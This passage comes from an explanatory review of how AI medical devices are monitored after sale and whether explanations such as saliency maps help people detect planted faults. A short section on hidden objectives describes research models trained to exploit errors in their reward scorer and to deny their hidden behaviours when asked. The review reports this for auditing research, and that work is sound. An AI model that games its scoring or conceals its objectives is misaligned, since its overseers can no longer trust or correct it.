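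Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked how often other warning signs accompanied a recall. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. For 22 of those 43, the researchers found nothing in either the US incident database or the safety notices of 18 European countries, so a hospital that watched both sources would have had no warning from them about these devices. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, so some of the recalls may have had nothing to do with AI.

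### Few tests of whether patients benefit

Even a very accurate bleed detector might not help patients, for example if radiologists would have found the same bleeds just as quickly. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence of benefit for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 to registered trials. Only three had a study that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission.

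The 1,059 radiology devices had three registered trials between them. Across all specialties, nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup, and three of those nine covered race or ethnicity.

The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a hospital ran independently after the device went on sale. The true number of devices tested on patient outcomes is probably higher than three, but it would have to be far higher for such testing to be common. The total number of authorised devices has since passed 1,600, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*.

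### What the rules asked for at the end of 2026

The US FDA can order a maker to collect data on a device already on sale. But Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, notes that the agency considers this power limited and says it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. In December 2026, Yesil reported that the FDA had signed a contract for a system to track AI devices in use.

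The agency has also made it easier for makers to change their models. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can get a plan for future updates approved along with the device. It then needs no new application for each update the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). According to Rotalinti and colleagues, the plan includes ways to test updates and reverse any that make the model worse.

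The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, was still a draft. It includes an example of a model card, which briefly summarizes a model's purpose and performance. Taylor reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, but it would only be a recommendation, like the oximeter guidance. Device makers have so far disclosed little about groups of patients. Of 691 AI devices cleared by 2023, 31 came with demographic details of study participants and 60 with an assessment of bias, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

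Fang, Cheuy and colleagues want regulators to consider allowing deployment only if the vendor supports monitoring. They also propose that the American College of Radiology include real-time monitoring in the accreditation process it is developing for AI.

In the European Union, makers must issue safety notices about corrective action and file periodic safety reports. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for makers and users of high-risk systems, which are likely to include AI medical devices. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices at the end of 2026, and the timetable Rotalinti and colleagues gave in April 2026 runs to August 2027.

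UK law requires makers to monitor their products after sale. Since 1 October 2024, it has also required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must list each program's current version and the year the hospital began using it. Data protection law may also apply. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that drift that disadvantages one group could make using a model unlawful even if the overall clinical risk is small.

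The most practical advice for hospitals comes from a professional body, the Royal College of Radiologists. Its 2026 guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, recommends that departments:

- compare the AI's results regularly with pathology results or patients' outcomes, or with radiologists' reports if those are not available;
- track how often radiologists disagree with the AI;
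- check performance separately on each type of scanner, and again after any update;
- watch for changes in the patients they see;
- report near misses as well as injuries to the MHRA.

These steps do not include feature attributions. For explanation, the college relies on the makers' model cards and on training that teaches staff when to overrule the AI. The training should also cover which patient groups the maker has validated the product for.

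UK rules may become stricter. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices throughout their working life and a public way to look up their safety records, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also called for more regular performance reports, a process for makers to report declining performance, and fines for those that break the law, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government has promised a formal response.

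## Experiments in which people looked for a planted fault

The FDA has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review its reasoning, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This assumes that people who see an explanation of a faulty model will notice the fault.

An ordinary model is a poor test of that assumption because nobody knows its correct explanation. If an examiner finds no fault, the model may have none, or the examiner may have missed one.

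Researchers plant a fault by training a model to rely on something irrelevant. They confirm that it does, then show the model to people who don't know what is wrong with it. Because the researchers know the fault, they know what the explanation should point to and whether people should have rejected the model. They can also show people a sound model to see how often an explanation makes them suspect a fault that isn't there.

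Planting a fault also guards against hindsight bias. In a well-known demonstration, LIME was used to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The snow is obvious to a reader who expects it, but someone examining an AI system in a hospital does not know which fault to look for.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

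To confirm that a network relied on the mark, they took images without it that the network had placed in some other class, and added the mark. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then moved into the chosen class:

spurious score = P(marked image → chosen class | unmarked image → another class)

Suppose a network classifies 200 unmarked X-rays as showing older children. If it classifies 180 of them as showing children before puberty once the tag is added, its score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every mark and class. This test uses counterfactual inputs and needs only the network's outputs, but the examiner must already suspect the mark.

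The researchers then judged the saliency maps with three measures. Each scores the visual similarity of two maps, with identical images scoring 1 and random ones close to 0.

- The known-fault measure compares the faulty network's map of a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. High similarity is good.
- The unknown-fault measure compares the faulty and sound networks' maps of an image without the mark. High similarity is bad, because the faulty network then looks normal.
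- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of a marked image. High similarity is bad, because the sound network then looks faulty.

These were the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Measure | Better if | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault | High | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown fault | Low | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

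The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it. With the plain gradient, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal map, compared with 0.56 for the sound network's maps. On the dog photographs, the sound network's maps were closer to the ideal, at 0.76 against 0.71. An examiner who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model uses it.

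In an earlier test, Guided Backpropagation's output barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights. Here, the method ranked best on the known-fault measure and worst on the other two. A method that outlines any sharp-edged object would produce this pattern, because it would highlight a tag regardless of what the network had learned.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning of an unknown fault if the examiner sees only images without the mark. The gradient's score of 0.37 means that the faulty and sound networks' maps looked fairly different, but an examiner usually has no second network for comparison, and two sound networks might differ just as much. The blur was even harder to detect. No attribution method reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew it was there.

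They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the examiner defines, such as a striped pattern. It detected the tag and the stripe without false alarms, but only when the examiner tested for them specifically, and it was less successful at detecting the blur. The other method ranks the training images by their influence on an output. For a marked image, the faulty network's ranking had more marked images near the top, but the examiner first had to choose a marked image.

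### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation. SmoothGrad, the saliency method in this test, averages gradient maps over many slightly noisy copies of an image.

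| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Judging by median ratings, only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model.

The ratings support explanations slightly more than that conclusion suggests. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model 3 and the sound one 4, so they seem to have noticed something. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company could easily deploy a model that its testers felt unsure about. People who saw the training images rated both models 3, so the images didn't help them tell the models apart.

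In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog photographs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map. A model that relied on the background got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 for the three kinds of map, while a sound model got 4, 4 and 3. Most participants said the faulty model's maps had not highlighted what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

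Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with ratings of 1, 2 and 1. They overwhelmingly said that they had relied on the predictions, which were visibly wrong, rather than on the maps. In a separate test, the researchers found that maps for wrongly labelled images looked much like those for correctly labelled ones. Judging a model by its predictions is a poor way to find a shortcut, because a model that uses one can give correct answers for as long as the shortcut works.

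### Clinicians who saw a biased model

Most of those participants were not experts in the task. In a 2023 randomised trial in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot meet the body's needs. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

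Each clinician read nine cases online, according to The Hospitalist. Six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. Researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

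Without AI, the clinicians made about 73% of the diagnoses correctly. The table shows how much that changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The university reports all of these figures except the last, which comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, and the researchers did not consider this a real recovery.

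The maps for the model biased by age clearly highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density falls with age. But a clinician had to notice this, realise that the model was estimating age, and then disregard its prediction. Jabbour says this is difficult because clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

The trial was limited because the clinicians read written cases in an online survey instead of examining real patients. The explanations were all heat maps, and a sentence such as "the patient's age raised this score" might have worked better. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, too few to notice that the model treated all patients over 80 the same way. An auditor who compared the model's errors in younger and older patients would have found the bias without a heat map.

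One alternative is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same illness in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The AI gave no explanations. When it withheld a prediction, clinicians saw a message saying that the model was deferring to them. The results cover only diagnoses where the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

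| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the illness was absent, although the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it did not. The experiment also tested withholding under favorable conditions, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

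### Experiments in which explanations helped

The best results come from a factory experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), in which Siemens workers looked for defects in 200 images of electronic products. All the workers saw an AI score and a picture of a faultless product, and some also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists used similar aids to look for lung lesions on X-rays.

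| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty cases that people identified and the share of normal cases they cleared. It rose in both experiments. But the factory workers overruled more of the AI's errors when they had heat maps, while the radiologists overruled fewer.

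If the AI is right about 90 of 100 X-rays, the radiologists' rates imply about 79 correct decisions with heat maps and 71 without. In a group of patients for whom the AI is right only 30 times in 100, they would make about 60 with heat maps and 62 without. So an explanation could raise accuracy overall and still slightly harm the patients for whom the AI is least accurate. The radiologists' lower rate of overruling the AI could be partly due to chance, but the factory result clearly does not carry over to them.

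A probable reason for the difference is how easily people can check what the map shows. A worker can compare the highlighted part with the picture of a faultless product, but a radiologist still has to decide whether a highlighted patch of lung is a lesion, which was the original question.

Newer experiments show a similar gap between following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88%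 agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across the kinds of explanation tested.

Some favourable studies could not have detected this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in the experiment was correct. In other cases, most of the benefit comes from the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when saliency maps were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

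The effect of explanations also depends on the user's expertise. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a dermatology experiment in which explanations led lay people to rely too much on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These findings are compatible if people who know less rely more on the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

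### Explanations of openly unfair models

Bias may be easier to see when the inputs have plain names. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed 818 people, most of them not experts, explanations of a model that recommended loans to men more often than to women. The model used five inputs, including sex. The explanations came from tools such as SHAP and LIME, or were altered versions of those tools' charts.

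People who understood the charts better noticed more bias and trusted the model less. Participants understood the charts much better when the charts stated each input's effect than when they had to infer it. In a controlled comparison, stating the effects also helped people detect the bias slightly better, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

This result is more hopeful than the one with clinicians, but the task was easier. A reader who sees "sex" beside a bar on a chart knows at once what the model used, whereas a highlighted collarbone has to be interpreted. All participants also saw a man and a woman who received different recommendations even though their other inputs were identical, which would reveal the bias without a chart. The study shows that clear explanations work better than unclear ones, but it had no group without explanations to compare them with.

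An explanation can also be accurate and still mislead. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) gave 83 people a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8%.

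All participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy figures. Another saw those figures, charts of each candidate's grades and other details, and the real exam results of similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of it revealed the rule. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and trusted it more than people who saw only the profiles and predictions. In that last group, 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

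The researchers had deliberately left out the scores that would have shown the importance of race and gender, so the experiment is not evidence against feature attribution. It shows how a company could reassure people with a detailed display that contains no false statements. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,150 people in which uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation did.

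### Hidden objectives in language models

Researchers have also begun to plant faults in language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), a model learned to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Anthropic's *AuditBench* provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The developers trained the models not to admit these behaviours when asked.

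Such tests are hard to repeat with people. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that an auditor who has learned the answer cannot repeat the same test, and that auditors differ in skill. Similarly, once clinicians know that a study's model overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people, testing them again does not show whether an explanation would have revealed the fault to them.

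### Explain, validate or simplify

Explanations can be useful without being perfect. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. Scientific models can likewise aid understanding despite being false. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, which is useful to a doctor deciding how much weight to give that output.

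They also cite Senoner's radiologists as evidence that explanations help experts overrule wrong predictions. With explanations, the factory workers did overrule more wrong predictions, but the radiologists overruled fewer. The radiologists' overall accuracy still improved, so the example supports the claim that explanations can help a human-AI team, but not that they help it catch the AI's errors.

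Explanations have a better record as a tool for engineers and auditors, who can follow up a suspicion. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. The visits did precede deaths, so the model could have done well in tests, but its predictions might fail if the pattern of visits changed. Someone who reads the list of important inputs can immediately spot that the model relies on these visits. The COVID-19 X-ray researchers similarly used saliency maps to find suspicious markers, then tested them by swapping them between images. The follow-up test is essential because saliency maps also highlight marks that a model ignores. It matters even more when the developer has an interest in the result, because a developer can build a model that gives auditors reassuring explanations.

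Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanations are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer. They caution against requiring explainability for clinical use, and would rather developers and hospitals thoroughly validate models on data from both inside and outside the place where the model was developed. The *JAMA* trial, published two years later, supports their view. Validation measures errors directly and does not depend on a clinician interpreting a heat map correctly.

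Validation misses shortcuts that work at every test site, and it can reveal a bias only if someone compares the right groups. Even when it reveals a high error rate, it may not show developers what to fix. Ghassemi and colleagues object to explanations for individual patients, but their objection does not rule out engineers using explanations to search for the cause of errors.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the premise that a model needs a separate explanation. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader does not know which those are. An explanation may also use different inputs from the model. Rudin argues that ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted its own formula for COMPAS,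 which included race, and inferred that the secret model used race too. COMPAS may instead have depended on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Rudin recommends using models simple enough to read. A list of three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin argues that simpler models need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

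The bar exam experiment fits this argument well. The model was a single rule about Black men, and a company that had to print the rule would have struggled to persuade anyone it was fair. Rudin accepts that readability is much harder to define for images, but she thinks developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. She also sees a commercial obstacle, because a company that charges for each prediction cannot easily sell three rules that fit on a card.

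Reading a model can show what it uses, but not always whether its answers are right for everyone. A pulse oximeter's short formula has no term for skin color, and a readable list of rules that predicted cost accurately would have been as biased as the care-management score.
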